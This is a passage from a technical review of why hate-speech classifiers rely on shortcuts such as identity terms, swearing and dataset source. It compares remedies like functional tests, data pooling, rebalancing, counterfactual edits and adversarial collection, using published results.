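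Even the first outcome could result from a shortcut, because the training and test examples come from the same challenge dataset. A model could close the gap by learning to ignore one added phrase, without getting better at negation. Liu and colleagues also warn that their method is uninformative if nearly all the examples have one label. This would be a problem for much of HateCheck, since eight of its 11 classes each contain only hateful or only harmless cases.

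*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later found the third outcome with a stronger model, RoBERTa, on the task of checking statements against tables of facts. After inoculation with 100 to 300 altered examples, the model performed better on the altered tests but worse on the original ones.

### AdaTest: test again after every repair

If a repair creates a new shortcut, developers can look for that shortcut and repair it too. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces a tool for this called AdaTest. A language model, GPT-3 in the paper's experiments, suggests test sentences similar to ones the classifier has failed or nearly failed. A person keeps the valid ones, and the language model uses them to suggest more. The developers then train the classifier on the failures and start testing again.

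In one example, a sentiment classifier rated neutral statements about immigration as negative. After a round of training, it rated them correctly but also rated "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, when the intended label was negative. It had apparently learned to treat the topic as a sign of neutrality. The next round of testing revealed this error, and further training with both kinds of sentence corrected it.

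Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with training on CheckList cases, using RoBERTa for sentiment analysis and duplicate-question detection. Each task covered six topics. For each topic, the CheckList version used 50 cases, while AdaTest started with five and had 42 to 56 on average after about three or four rounds. Both methods mixed the new cases with an equal amount of original training data. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on all six topics. PAWS and DynaSent are harder datasets from other sources.

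| Training | Duplicates: original data | Duplicates: PAWS | Sentiment: original data | Sentiment: DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 91.9 | 44.4 | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| With CheckList cases | 91.0 | 32.9 | 76.3 | 63.0 |
| With AdaTest cases | 91.1 | 53.8 | 75.8 | 67.0 |

Training on the CheckList cases often made the model fail on topics it had previously handled well, while training on AdaTest's cases rarely did. AdaTest's cases were also more varied, which could explain part of the difference, but models trained on only its first round tended to break on other topics too, which suggests that the repeated testing mattered. The model trained with AdaTest still did poorly, with an accuracy of 53.8% on a yes-or-no question.

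A software team building a classifier to find tasks in emails and meeting notes also tried AdaTest. On two new datasets from sources outside the training data, the classifier's F1 scores were 51.4 and 54.4. Examples that the team had written earlier with GPT-3 raised them to 65.6 and 66.0, and about three hours of repairs with AdaTest raised them to 77.3 and 76.5. Scores on new datasets are better evidence of a repair than scores on the tests that guided it, but these results come from one team and one task.

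Ribeiro and Lundberg had 24 people without technical training look for harmless political statements that Perspective labeled toxic, but they did not use AdaTest to retrain a hate-speech classifier. The participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it. But when they wrote on behalf of the opposite political side, people from that side were only half as likely to accept the statements as something they would post. Anyone who uses AdaTest to fix how a classifier treats a group should therefore involve members of that group.

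### Larger language models

BERT and RoBERTa are old, and the results may differ for larger language models, which start with more general knowledge but can also memorise more. Evidence from another field suggests that the gap between familiar and new tests remains, at least for small models. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes models trained to work out what other people know and believe. Their accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on datasets used in training but did not improve on a dataset left out of training. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning on labelled cases.

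In a hate-speech study, Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open language models on labelled social media posts, using up to 5,000 from each of nine datasets. They used checklists, in eight languages, only for testing. All nine models improved in Vietnamese, but seven got worse in Mandarin. The F1 score of Google's Gemma, for instance, rose from 83.1 to 88.7 in Vietnamese and fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin.

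Ng and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin posts lacked the kinds of disguised text in the checklist, such as characters split into parts or words written in Latin letters. They attribute some other declines to label imbalance, but that cannot explain the Mandarin result, because half of the sampled Mandarin posts were hateful. They recommend adding counter-speech and disguised text to the training data. If developers took those examples from the checklist, it would no longer be an independent test of the same behaviours.

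More varied examples might cause less damage than templates. *PersonaHate* (2026) fine-tuned four existing classifiers on posts that language models had written in the voices of different personas, and their average F1 rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points. The average includes tests on machine-written posts as well as human-written ones, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with machine-written text.

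### Keeping classes of tests back

Once developers train on a functional test, a good score on it no longer shows that the classifier can handle new text of that kind. Holding out a few cases from each test does not solve this, because the cases used for training contain the same cues. The results on HateCheck suggest holding out whole classes of tests and choosing them before training starts.

The withheld classes need both hateful and harmless cases. HateCheck's spelling class would be a poor choice on its own, because all 760 of its cases are hateful and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. The negation class has 140 hateful cases and 133 harmless ones, so the same classifier would get 133 wrong. Developers also need to measure both error rates on ordinary posts, which is where BERT's new shortcut about spaced letters showed up.

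Developers could also train 11 copies of the classifier, each with a different class withheld, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did. This estimates how well the training method works on unfamiliar kinds of text. But if they then train a final classifier on all 11 classes, they have no unused class left to test it on. They face the same problem if they keep adjusting a classifier until its score on a withheld class improves.

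Developers therefore need new tests each time they train on the old ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that training on AdaTest's cases "invalidates" them for testing, but consider this acceptable because the tool makes it easy to create replacements. HateCheck took far more work to build, so it would be much harder to replace after being used for training.

Outsiders may not know whether a company has already trained its classifier on checklist cases. Shen and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.999 for OpenAI's moderation service on HateCheck and suggested that its training data may have included part of the suite. A very good classifier could also reach that score. Even testing the service on fresh templates for the same behaviours would not show which explanation is right, because it could pass by using cues it had learned from HateCheck. Testing for reliance on those cues would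 require new classes of cases, including harmless text with features that HateCheck pairs only with hate, such as spaced-out letters.

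## Adding, pooling and balancing training data

Using "more diverse training data" can mean three different things. Suppose, as before, that a dataset has 200 comments with a certain term, and 160 of them are hateful. Its developers could collect ten times as many comments in the same way, which would give them about 2,000 with the term, about 1,600 of them hateful. They could add comments from other websites or research teams. Or they could add harmless comments that contain the term, until comments with the term are no more likely to be hateful than the rest.

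If a team collects more comments from the same source, 80% of those with the term will still be hateful, and the cue will be easier to detect, as the z-statistic showed. A new source may raise or lower that share, depending on how people there use the term and how the team chose the posts. Only adding harmless comments with the term is certain to weaken the cue. Many experiments make two or three of these changes at once, so working out which one helped takes some care.

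### Rebalancing one word at a time

Dixon and colleagues tried to weaken the link between identity terms and toxicity directly. They trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They compared each identity term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in all comments. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many harmless texts each term needed.

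| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio | Harmless texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 3,200 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 | 310 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 | 770 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 | 80 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 130 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 260 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 130 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 | none |
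| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 | none |

If a term is r times as common in toxic comments as in all comments, a comment with the term is r times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. To bring it down to the average, the dataset needs r times as many comments with the term, and all the new ones must be harmless. For a term that occurs in n comments, the number to add is

a = n(r − 1)

"Gay" occurred in about 640 comments, so it needed about 640 × 5 = 3,200 more. The estimates for the 13 terms with published figures total about 4,900, close to the 4,620 texts the team added. Most of the added texts therefore probably contained "gay".

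The team took the new texts from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed to be harmless. It checked 1,000 of them and confirmed this for 99.5%. The team also balanced each term separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. Without this step, most of the harmless examples might have been long, and the classifier could have kept treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity in short comments like "I am a gay man".

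The team trained a control classifier with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles to check whether extra text would help regardless of its content. They trained each version ten times and tested them all on 31,866 real comments and on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates such as "I hate all [identity]". AUC measures how well a classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. The last two rows show the sum of the gaps between each term's error rate and the overall rate.

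| Measure | No additions | Random texts added | Texts with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, real comments | 96.0% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| AUC, template sentences | 95.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| False-positive differences | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| False-negative differences | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

Each of the 51 terms can add at most 1 to a sum, so sums this large must cover all ten training runs. On that reading, the average gap between a term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 14.5 percentage points to 10.4. Adding random texts did not reduce this gap, so more text was not enough, and the benefit came from changing what went with the identity terms.

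AUC also rose on the template sentences. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a comment, the improvement was more than a trade of one kind of error for the other. The new texts were encyclopedia prose, unlike the test sentences, so the classifier cannot have improved by memorising the test's wording, as BERT could when it trained on HateCheck. But most of the gap remained. The false-negative figure also measures only differences between terms, so it would not change if the classifier missed more abuse of every group by the same amount.

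The template sentences are also simpler than real comments about these groups. A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), added a test set of nearly two million real comments, 450,000 of them labeled with the identities they mention.

### Training on one dataset, testing on another

Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on others to see how much the source of the data matters. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) did this in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, using BERT and four datasets of English tweets: Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, and OLID, which has 14,100 tweets labelled for offensive language.

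The datasets use different labels, so the researchers merged the labels into two classes. They counted racism, sexism, hate speech and offensive language as abusive, and everything else, including spam, as harmless. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two classes, in percent.

| Trained on | Abusive share | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
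| Davidson | 77% | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 32% | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 33% | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

The researchers did not hold dataset size constant, but size explains little of the pattern. The Founta dataset has about seven times as many tweets as OLID, yet the classifier trained on Founta did slightly worse than the one trained on OLID on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and only slightly better on the Davidson tweets. Tonneau and colleagues likewise found that the amount of labelled data did not predict performance on random tweets.

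Swamy and colleagues conclude that datasets with a larger share of abusive tweets produce classifiers that transfer better, but they compared only four datasets, and some of the results don't fit. On OLID, the classifier trained on the Founta data, with 32% abusive tweets, did better than the one trained on the Davidson data, with 77%. The Waseem and Hovy classifier probably did badly because its data contained only 17 racist tweets after users or Twitter had removed many of the originals, so it learned about little besides sexism.

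A classifier can transfer well between datasets and still rely on a shortcut, because the datasets can share it. The Davidson, Founta and OLID labels all count offensive language as abuse, so a classifier that flagged swear words would do fairly well on all three. Sap and colleagues also found a link between African American English and these labels in both the Davidson and Founta data. Swamy and colleagues cite a count of 2,161 Davidson tweets in the dialect that annotators marked as offensive or hateful because of a word the writers were using to show that they belonged to the group. A classifier that learned to penalise such tweets in one dataset would also penalise them in the other, and its score would not fall.

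This may help explain a result in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* (2021). Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner standardised the labels of nine datasets and found that classifiers trained to detect toxic, abusive or offensive language transferred better than those trained to detect hate speech. Swearing and insults are much the same in every dataset, while what counts as hate speech depends more on the target and on each team's definition.

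### Thirteen datasets in one pool

If every dataset is too narrow, developers can combine them. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) pooled 83,230 English tweets, 33% of them hateful, from 13 datasets.

They had to reconcile labels that did not match. They relabelled all specific types of hate, such as sexism, as "hate". Where a dataset recorded only offensive language, they kept the offensive tweets aimed at a group and assumed that these were hate speech. Where a dataset distinguished hateful from merely offensive tweets, they used only the hateful ones as examples of hate. They seem to have dropped the merely offensive ones. The Davidson dataset has 19,190 offensive tweets but contributed only 1,363 hateful and 4,088 harmless tweets to the pool, close to its original numbers for those two labels.

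This avoids a conflict over the definition, but it removes many of the examples that could teach a classifier that swearing is not hate. Röttger and colleagues kept the Davidson dataset's offensive tweets as non-hateful examples, and the resulting BERT model rarely misclassified swearing as hate.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained four language models of BERT's size, two of which, TimeLMs and BERTweet, had been pretrained on large numbers of tweets. They trained each model separately on the single dataset that worked best for it, on a sample of the pool the same size as that dataset, and on the whole pool of about 58,000 tweets. They tested the models on held-out tweets from 12 of the datasets and on 171 new tweets from outside the datasets. Results are F1 scores averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

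| Model | Size of dataset and sample | 12 tests: one dataset | 12 tests: sample | 12 tests: whole pool | New tweets: one dataset | New tweets: sample | New tweets: whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2,100 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1,150 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| TimeLMs | 1,150 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| BERTweet | 5,300 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

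The mixed samples beat the single datasets of the same size on the 12 tests, and the researchers take this as evidence that diverse training data helps. Much of the difference comes from one test, a collection of tweets about East Asian people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Without that test, the average advantage of the mixed samples shrinks to 7.5 points for BERTweet and about 2 for BERT, and disappears for RoBERTa and TimeLMs.

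The pandemic test is poor because 746 of its 767 tweets are hateful. BERT scored 49.3 on it when trained on the whole pool, compared with 19.8 when trained on a single dataset. A classifier that flagged every tweet would also score 49.3, though Antypas and Camacho-Collados give BERT's improvement as an example of what diverse data can do.

The pool also contained training tweets from the same collections as all 12 tests, so these scores measure how well the models handled familiar sources. The 171 new tweets are closer to an out-of-distribution test. On them, every model did better when trained on the small mixed sample than on the whole pool, which was 11 to 51 times as large. This may be because the sample had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. Training on balanced labels makes a classifier more likely to flag tweets as hateful, and BERT trained on the whole pool apparently flagged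 very few, since a classifier that flagged none of the new tweets would score 46.9. Lowering BERT's threshold for flagging might have helped as much as training on the balanced sample. The exact scores are unreliable because only 20 of the 171 tweets are hateful and a single annotator labelled them.

Two examples suggest that pooling can weaken a shortcut. In a version of the task with separate labels for each type of hate, TimeLMs trained only on HateXplain classified two affectionate tweets, one of them a birthday greeting, as sexist because they addressed someone with sexist insults. When trained on the pooled data, the model got both right. The examples were picked from an error analysis, so they can't show how often pooling corrected such mistakes.

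### How the source comes to predict the label

Pooling can also create a shortcut that neither dataset had. Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts from each of two websites, and 800 posts from the first site are hateful but only 100 from the second are. A classifier trained only on the first site can't use the site's hashtags, layout or favourite topics to tell hateful posts from harmless ones, because both kinds share them. Once the team combines the data, those features help predict whether a post is hateful because they show which site it came from. A rule that flags every post from the first site and none from the second is right for 1,700 of the 2,000 posts, but it wrongly flags 200 harmless posts and misses 100 hateful ones.

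The best evidence that this happens comes from medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They compared classifiers trained on one dataset with classifiers trained on two, and tested both on scans from the same two sources. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on healthy or diseased scans from either source.

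Adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, although it should have helped because the test included scans from it. In 37 of those 47, the classifier became more accurate on scans for which guessing by hospital gives the right answer and less accurate on the others. A classifier that had only learned more about the disease should not have become less accurate on either group.

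A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features that the networks had learned for detecting disease, even for hospitals that were not in the networks' training data. Another network, given only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of a scan, could tell which of two pairs of datasets the scan came from 99.6% of the time.

The harm depended on the disease and on how much its frequency differed between hospitals. Adding a source usually did more harm if the disease was rarer there than in the original data. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to detect, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder. Compton and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies more on which hospital an image came from when the disease is hard to see. If so, hate-speech classifiers would be more prone to this kind of shortcut with implied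 hate than with slurs and threats.

The obvious fix is to make the label equally common in every source. The researchers did this by discarding healthy scans from the hospital where the disease was rarer. In the invented example, the team would have to discard 875 of the second site's 900 harmless posts, leaving 100 hateful posts and 25 harmless ones.

In 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, balancing the pooled data improved the result, but in 14 of the 47, training on one hospital's data was still better than training on balanced data from two. Balancing also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful scans.

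In another comparison, Compton and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same. Training on data from two hospitals gave worse results than training on data from one in 51% of cases without balancing and in 16% with it. The size and sources of the data were the same, so the difference came from the mix of labels. But balancing removed the link between hospital and disease and also raised the overall share of diseased scans, and that increase alone could help a classifier that was missing most of the disease.

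Hate-speech pools have the same structure. In the pool that Antypas and Camacho-Collados built, 97% of the tweets from the pandemic dataset were hateful, but only 8% of those from OLID were. A classifier could do well on both by flagging tweets that mention China and Covid-19 and passing most of those about American politics. The researchers did not test for this, though they could have measured false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each source, or checked whether a tweet's dataset can be identified from the model's internal features. A short post may be harder to trace to its source than an X-ray, so the percentages that Compton and colleagues found for images don't show how often pooling harms a text classifier.

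Another way to pool datasets is to let each keep its own definition of hate speech. PsyPost's *New machine learning model finds hate tweeting mainly originates from right-leaning figures* describes a BERT model with shared layers trained on all the datasets and a separate final layer for each one. Each final layer can adjust to how common hate is in its own dataset, so the shared layers may be less likely to learn which dataset a post came from. According to the article, the model did better across datasets than existing models.

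### Mixing styles, platforms and languages

In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) trained models on either explicit or implied hate and tested them on the other, using four datasets. When trained on implied hate, BERT and three similar models missed about half of the explicit hate in two of the datasets, although nearly everything they flagged was hateful. The models evidently did not learn a general idea of hate that covers the easier, explicit cases.

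In the other direction, models trained on explicit hate caught all the implicit hate in one dataset, AbuseEval, but only 14% of their flags were correct. The models were probably flagging nearly everything, since about 14% of AbuseEval's texts are hateful when the explicit hate is left out. They may have seen too few harmless texts in training. Zhao and colleagues instead blame reliance on surface cues such as slurs, but a model that relied on slurs should have missed implicit hate.

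Their own remedy is a training method that tries to separate a writer's intent from a post's style, target and platform, without adding data. But their datasets show why pooling styles needs care. Implicit posts make up 97% of the hateful posts in one dataset and 11% in another, so if the two were pooled, the style of hateful posts would be strongly correlated with their source.

Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a BERT-based model on about 104,000 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm before training it on hate speech. They reasoned that sarcasm and hate speech both hide hostility behind indirect wording. On ETHOS, a set of 998 comments, the share of hate that the model caught rose by 9.7% and its AUC rose by 7.8%.

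The result was less favourable for implicit hate, which the sarcasm was meant to help detect. On a test with no explicit hate, a larger share of the model's flags was correct, but it caught 7.4% less of the hate. Cabrera and colleagues think the model had become more cautious, which a higher threshold could also have achieved. They did not train a version on the same number of ordinary Reddit comments, so the gain on ETHOS may come mostly from extra training on informal writing rather than from the sarcasm.

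Pooling has mixed effects across languages too, as the opposite results that Ng and colleagues found for Vietnamese and Mandarin show.

### Groups and cues that the additions left out

Added data helps most with the groups it covers. None of the individual datasets in the pooling experiment was about East Asian people, and models trained on just one of them missed most of the hate in the pandemic tweets. Models trained on HateXplain alone, which gave them only 21 examples of hate against disabled people, recognised none of it in the test. Training on the pooled data raised the F1 score for that category to about 75.

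Even that gain may come partly from a shortcut. Of the pool's 1,438 tweets with hate against disabled people, 1,387 came from one dataset, which contributed no harmless tweets. A model could score well by treating the insults and topics typical of that dataset as hate. Antypas and Camacho-Collados did not test harmless posts about disabled people, so their results don't show whether the models learned to detect hatred or to flag mentions of disability.

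Transfer to new groups may be easier when one team collects and labels all the data. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz trained classifiers on some topics of hate and tested them on others. On average, these classifiers reached 96% of the performance of classifiers trained on the target topic in English and 92% in Turkish. Data on gender and religion transferred best and data on sports worst. These losses are much smaller than most of those between datasets, which suggests that differences in definition and collection reduce performance more than differences in topic. But any shortcut present throughout the collection, such as swearing, would also transfer between its topics.

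Dixon and colleagues leave the question open for identity terms, because they added up the improvement over all their terms and did not say how much of it went to terms that had received few or no new texts. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, terms for LGBTQIA+ people still raised Perspective's scores, but the audit doesn't test the method because outsiders don't know whether Jigsaw still balanced its training data in this way.

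The method is also hard to extend to other cues. Wikipedia has plenty of harmless text containing the word "gay", which nobody has to label, but it has very little friendly swearing, few reclaimed slurs and hardly any African American English. To weaken those cues, developers need real posts that people have judged to be harmless. Annotators who misread African American English would label many harmless posts as offensive, which would strengthen the dialect cue.

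## Counterfactual, adversarial and synthetic training examples

When developers can't find enough harmless posts that contain a cue, people or language models can write them, for example by editing labeled texts. If the training data include "Muslims are a threat to this country", an editor can add "not" and label the new sentence harmless. Both sentences contain "Muslims", so a classifier can't use that word to distinguish them. Training data that include minimally edited copies of existing examples like this are called counterfactually augmented data.

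In adversarial collection, annotators write texts to fool a working classifier. If the classifier fails to flag "My new manager is a woman" followed by an emoji of disgust, an annotator might add that text to the training data, labelled as hateful. Synthetic examples come from a language model. Given ten neutral sentences about Asian people, a model might generate "My neighbour's parents moved here from Vietnam", which developers would label harmless.

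### Reversing film reviews

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the opinion in 2,500 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one edited version of each.

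Adding edited reviews also doubles the training data, so the fairest comparison is with a classifier trained on about 3,400 original reviews. The table shows percent accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine, a simple classifier trained here on weighted word counts.

| Training data | Simple classifier: original reviews | Simple classifier: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
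|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Trained without edited examples, the simple classifier did little better than guessing on edited reviews. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Editors kept such words when they reversed a review's sentiment, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either.

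The edited test reviews came from the same project as the edited training reviews, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning patterns in how the editors write. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. Compared with BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews, BERT trained on the combined data was 5.1 percentage points more accurate on Amazon reviews, 4.1 points more accurate on Yelp reviews and 3.6 points more accurate on tweets, but 1.7 points less accurate on the original film reviews.

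The edits also left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. This probably did little harm, because half of the reviews in each set were positive, so whether a review had been edited gave no clue to its label.

### Edits that change the group's name

An editor can make "I hate immigrants" harmless by changing it to "I love immigrants" or "I hate spiders". Only the first edit keeps the identity term, so the two have opposite effects on the term's association with hate. The table uses an invented dataset of 200 comments containing a certain identity term, of which 160 are hateful, and shows what happens if editors write a harmless version of each hateful comment.

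| Edit | Hateful comments with the term | Harmless comments with the term | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Keep the term, remove the hostility | 160 | 200 | 44% |
| Keep the hostility, replace the term | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Replacing the group's name leaves the link between the name and the label as strong as before. It also adds 160 harmless comments with hostile wording, which makes hostility a weaker sign of hate. A classifier trained on these pairs could plausibly learn that the group's name determines the label.

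Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked for this effect in sexism and hate-speech classifiers. They trained one version of each classifier on original texts only and another on a mix of original and edited texts. Edited texts made up about half of the mix for hate speech and about a quarter for sexism. They then tested both versions on HateCheck and on unedited posts that contain identity terms or gendered words. The table gives BERT's error rates in percent.

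| Task and test | False positives: originals only | False positives: with edits | Missed: originals only | Missed: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36 | 43 | 44 | 24 |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 | 8 | 35 | 13 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32 | 49 | 57 | 41 |

Training on edited texts reduced missed abuse in all four tests but raised the false-positive rate in three. A simpler classifier, logistic regression on word counts, had more false positives in all four. On HateCheck's cases about women, BERT's balanced accuracy was about 55% with or without the edits, so the extra false positives offset the drop in missed abuse. On the two sets of posts, balanced accuracy rose modestly, from 60% to about 66%.

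To find out which edits were responsible, Sen and colleagues trained further versions with edited texts as a fifth of the data. Edits to identity terms or gendered words led to the highest false-positive rates for hate speech on both tests, and for sexism on HateCheck. Mixing these edits in equal parts with more general ones, such as inserting a negation, produced fewer false positives on HateCheck's hate-speech test without lowering F1. The ranking of edit types was less clear on the collected posts.

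The exception in the table fits this explanation. About 55% of the edits in the hate-speech data changed words that express emotion, which usually leaves the group's name in place. So BERT learned to classify sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless, and HateCheck tests this kind of sentence. But BERT's false-positive rate rose on collected posts, where harmless mentions of a group take many other forms.

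The mix of labels in the training set may explain part of the result for sexism. Half the set was original sexist texts, a quarter was original non-sexist texts, and a quarter was edited texts, all non-sexist. Two-thirds of the unedited texts were therefore sexist. If BERT could recognise edited texts, as it could with film reviews, it may have learned to expect sexism in unedited ones, which were the only kind in the test. Sen and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require editing non-sexist texts to be sexist as well as the reverse.

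### Why partial edits can fail

Whether a text is hate speech depends on several features, including who the target is, what the writer claims about them and whether the writer endorses the claim. If editors always change the same feature when they create counterfactual training examples, a classifier may learn to ignore the others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this problem with a linear classifier and artificial data.

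Suppose two real features and one shortcut all tend to be positive for one label and negative for the other. An editor reverses an example's label by reversing one of the real features. The other real feature and the shortcut keep their old values, so across the original and edited examples, neither correlates with the label any longer. The classifier therefore gives both zero weight, because nothing in the data distinguishes the real feature from the shortcut.

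Whether this does more harm than good depends on how much the edited feature matters. Let a be its share of the real features' combined strength, measured by squared size, and suppose the shortcut is as strong as the real features together. The error below is the average squared difference from the score of a classifier that uses all the real features and ignores the shortcut, on data where the shortcut has become random. Under Joshi and He's assumptions it works out as follows:

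error without edits = 1/6

error with partial edits = 1/2 − a/(1 + a)

If editors change all the real features, a is 1 and the error is zero. If the edited feature supplies only a fifth of the strength, the error is 1/3, twice as large as without edits. By these formulas, edits increase the error when a is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77. By either threshold, editing only a minor feature increases the error.

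They found a similar pattern in natural language inference. They trained one RoBERTa model on 700 original SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions, all with the same kind of edit, and another on 1,400 ordinary pairs. When every edit inserted words, the first model scored higher than the second on new examples with insertions (79.3% versus 74.9%). But it scored lower on examples with replaced words (67.8% versus 75.2%) and on examples with a changed negation (55.0% versus 69.3%). Training on a broader kind of edit, replacing short phrases, carried over better to other edits. Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose as the researchers included more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

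Editors can also strengthen an existing cue. Most SNLI hypotheses with a negation were already contradictions, and the share was higher in the edited data. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

Freer rewriting could cover more features. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to reverse a text's sentiment with larger changes than a minimal edit allows. Training on these versions improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. But larger changes can also alter more features unrelated to the label.

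### Four rounds of trying to fool a classifier

In adversarial collection, annotators can search for whatever the classifier gets wrong, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which features to change. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators did this over four rounds and produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. After each round, the researchers trained a new RoBERTa classifier on the enlarged dataset, and the annotators then tried to fool the new classifier.

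The process started with a classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets. In the first round, annotators invented texts freely. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, such as negated hate. In the third and fourth, they took ideas from real hateful websites, and in the fourth each annotator also focused on a particular group. From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of the other half, with the opposite label. The table shows the percentage of entries that each round's classifier got wrong.

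| Round | Training data | All entries | Harmless entries | Hateful entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older datasets | 54.7 | 64.6 | 49.2 |
| 2 | Older datasets and round 1 | 34.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 3 | Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 35.1 |
| 4 | Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 31.7 |

The paper's text swaps the figures for harmless and hateful entries, but only the order in this table fits the totals. Classifiers became harder to fool, especially with harmless text, but the fourth-round classifier still missed 44.5% of implied hate. The rates are not strictly comparable across rounds. Annotators became more skilled, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But they wrote the edited versions without seeing the classifier's answers, which probably made later rounds easier for the classifier.

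On HateCheck, a fixed test, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to about 95% for the fourth, which was right on 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones. The fourth did far better than any of the four systems in the original HateCheck paper. But the second classifier, trained on the older data and the first round, did worse than the first on harmless cases, getting 67% right. About 65% of the first round's entries were hateful and none had a harmless counterpart, so the classifier may have learned to flag too readily. The next round added the edited pairs, and the third classifier did much better on the project's later test sets.

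HateCheck was not a fully independent test, though. The second round's list of weaknesses resembles the one HateCheck tests, and Vidgen worked on both projects. In the dataset, 21 entries match HateCheck cases except for capitalization and punctuation. The researchers also repeated each of the second round's roughly 8,000 training entries 100 times, so the third and fourth classifiers trained on more copies of these entries than of the older data.

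Adversarial collection can introduce its own shortcuts. Many annotators in the second round used templates that paired a group's name with an insult. The researchers banned these templates because they gave the classifier an easy rule to learn. The classifier also seemed to learn individual annotators' habits, since it did well on a random split of the second round's data but substantially worse on entries by annotators whose writing it had not seen. About half of each test set in the paper therefore comes from annotators who contributed nothing to the training data.

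### A cue that the four rounds missed

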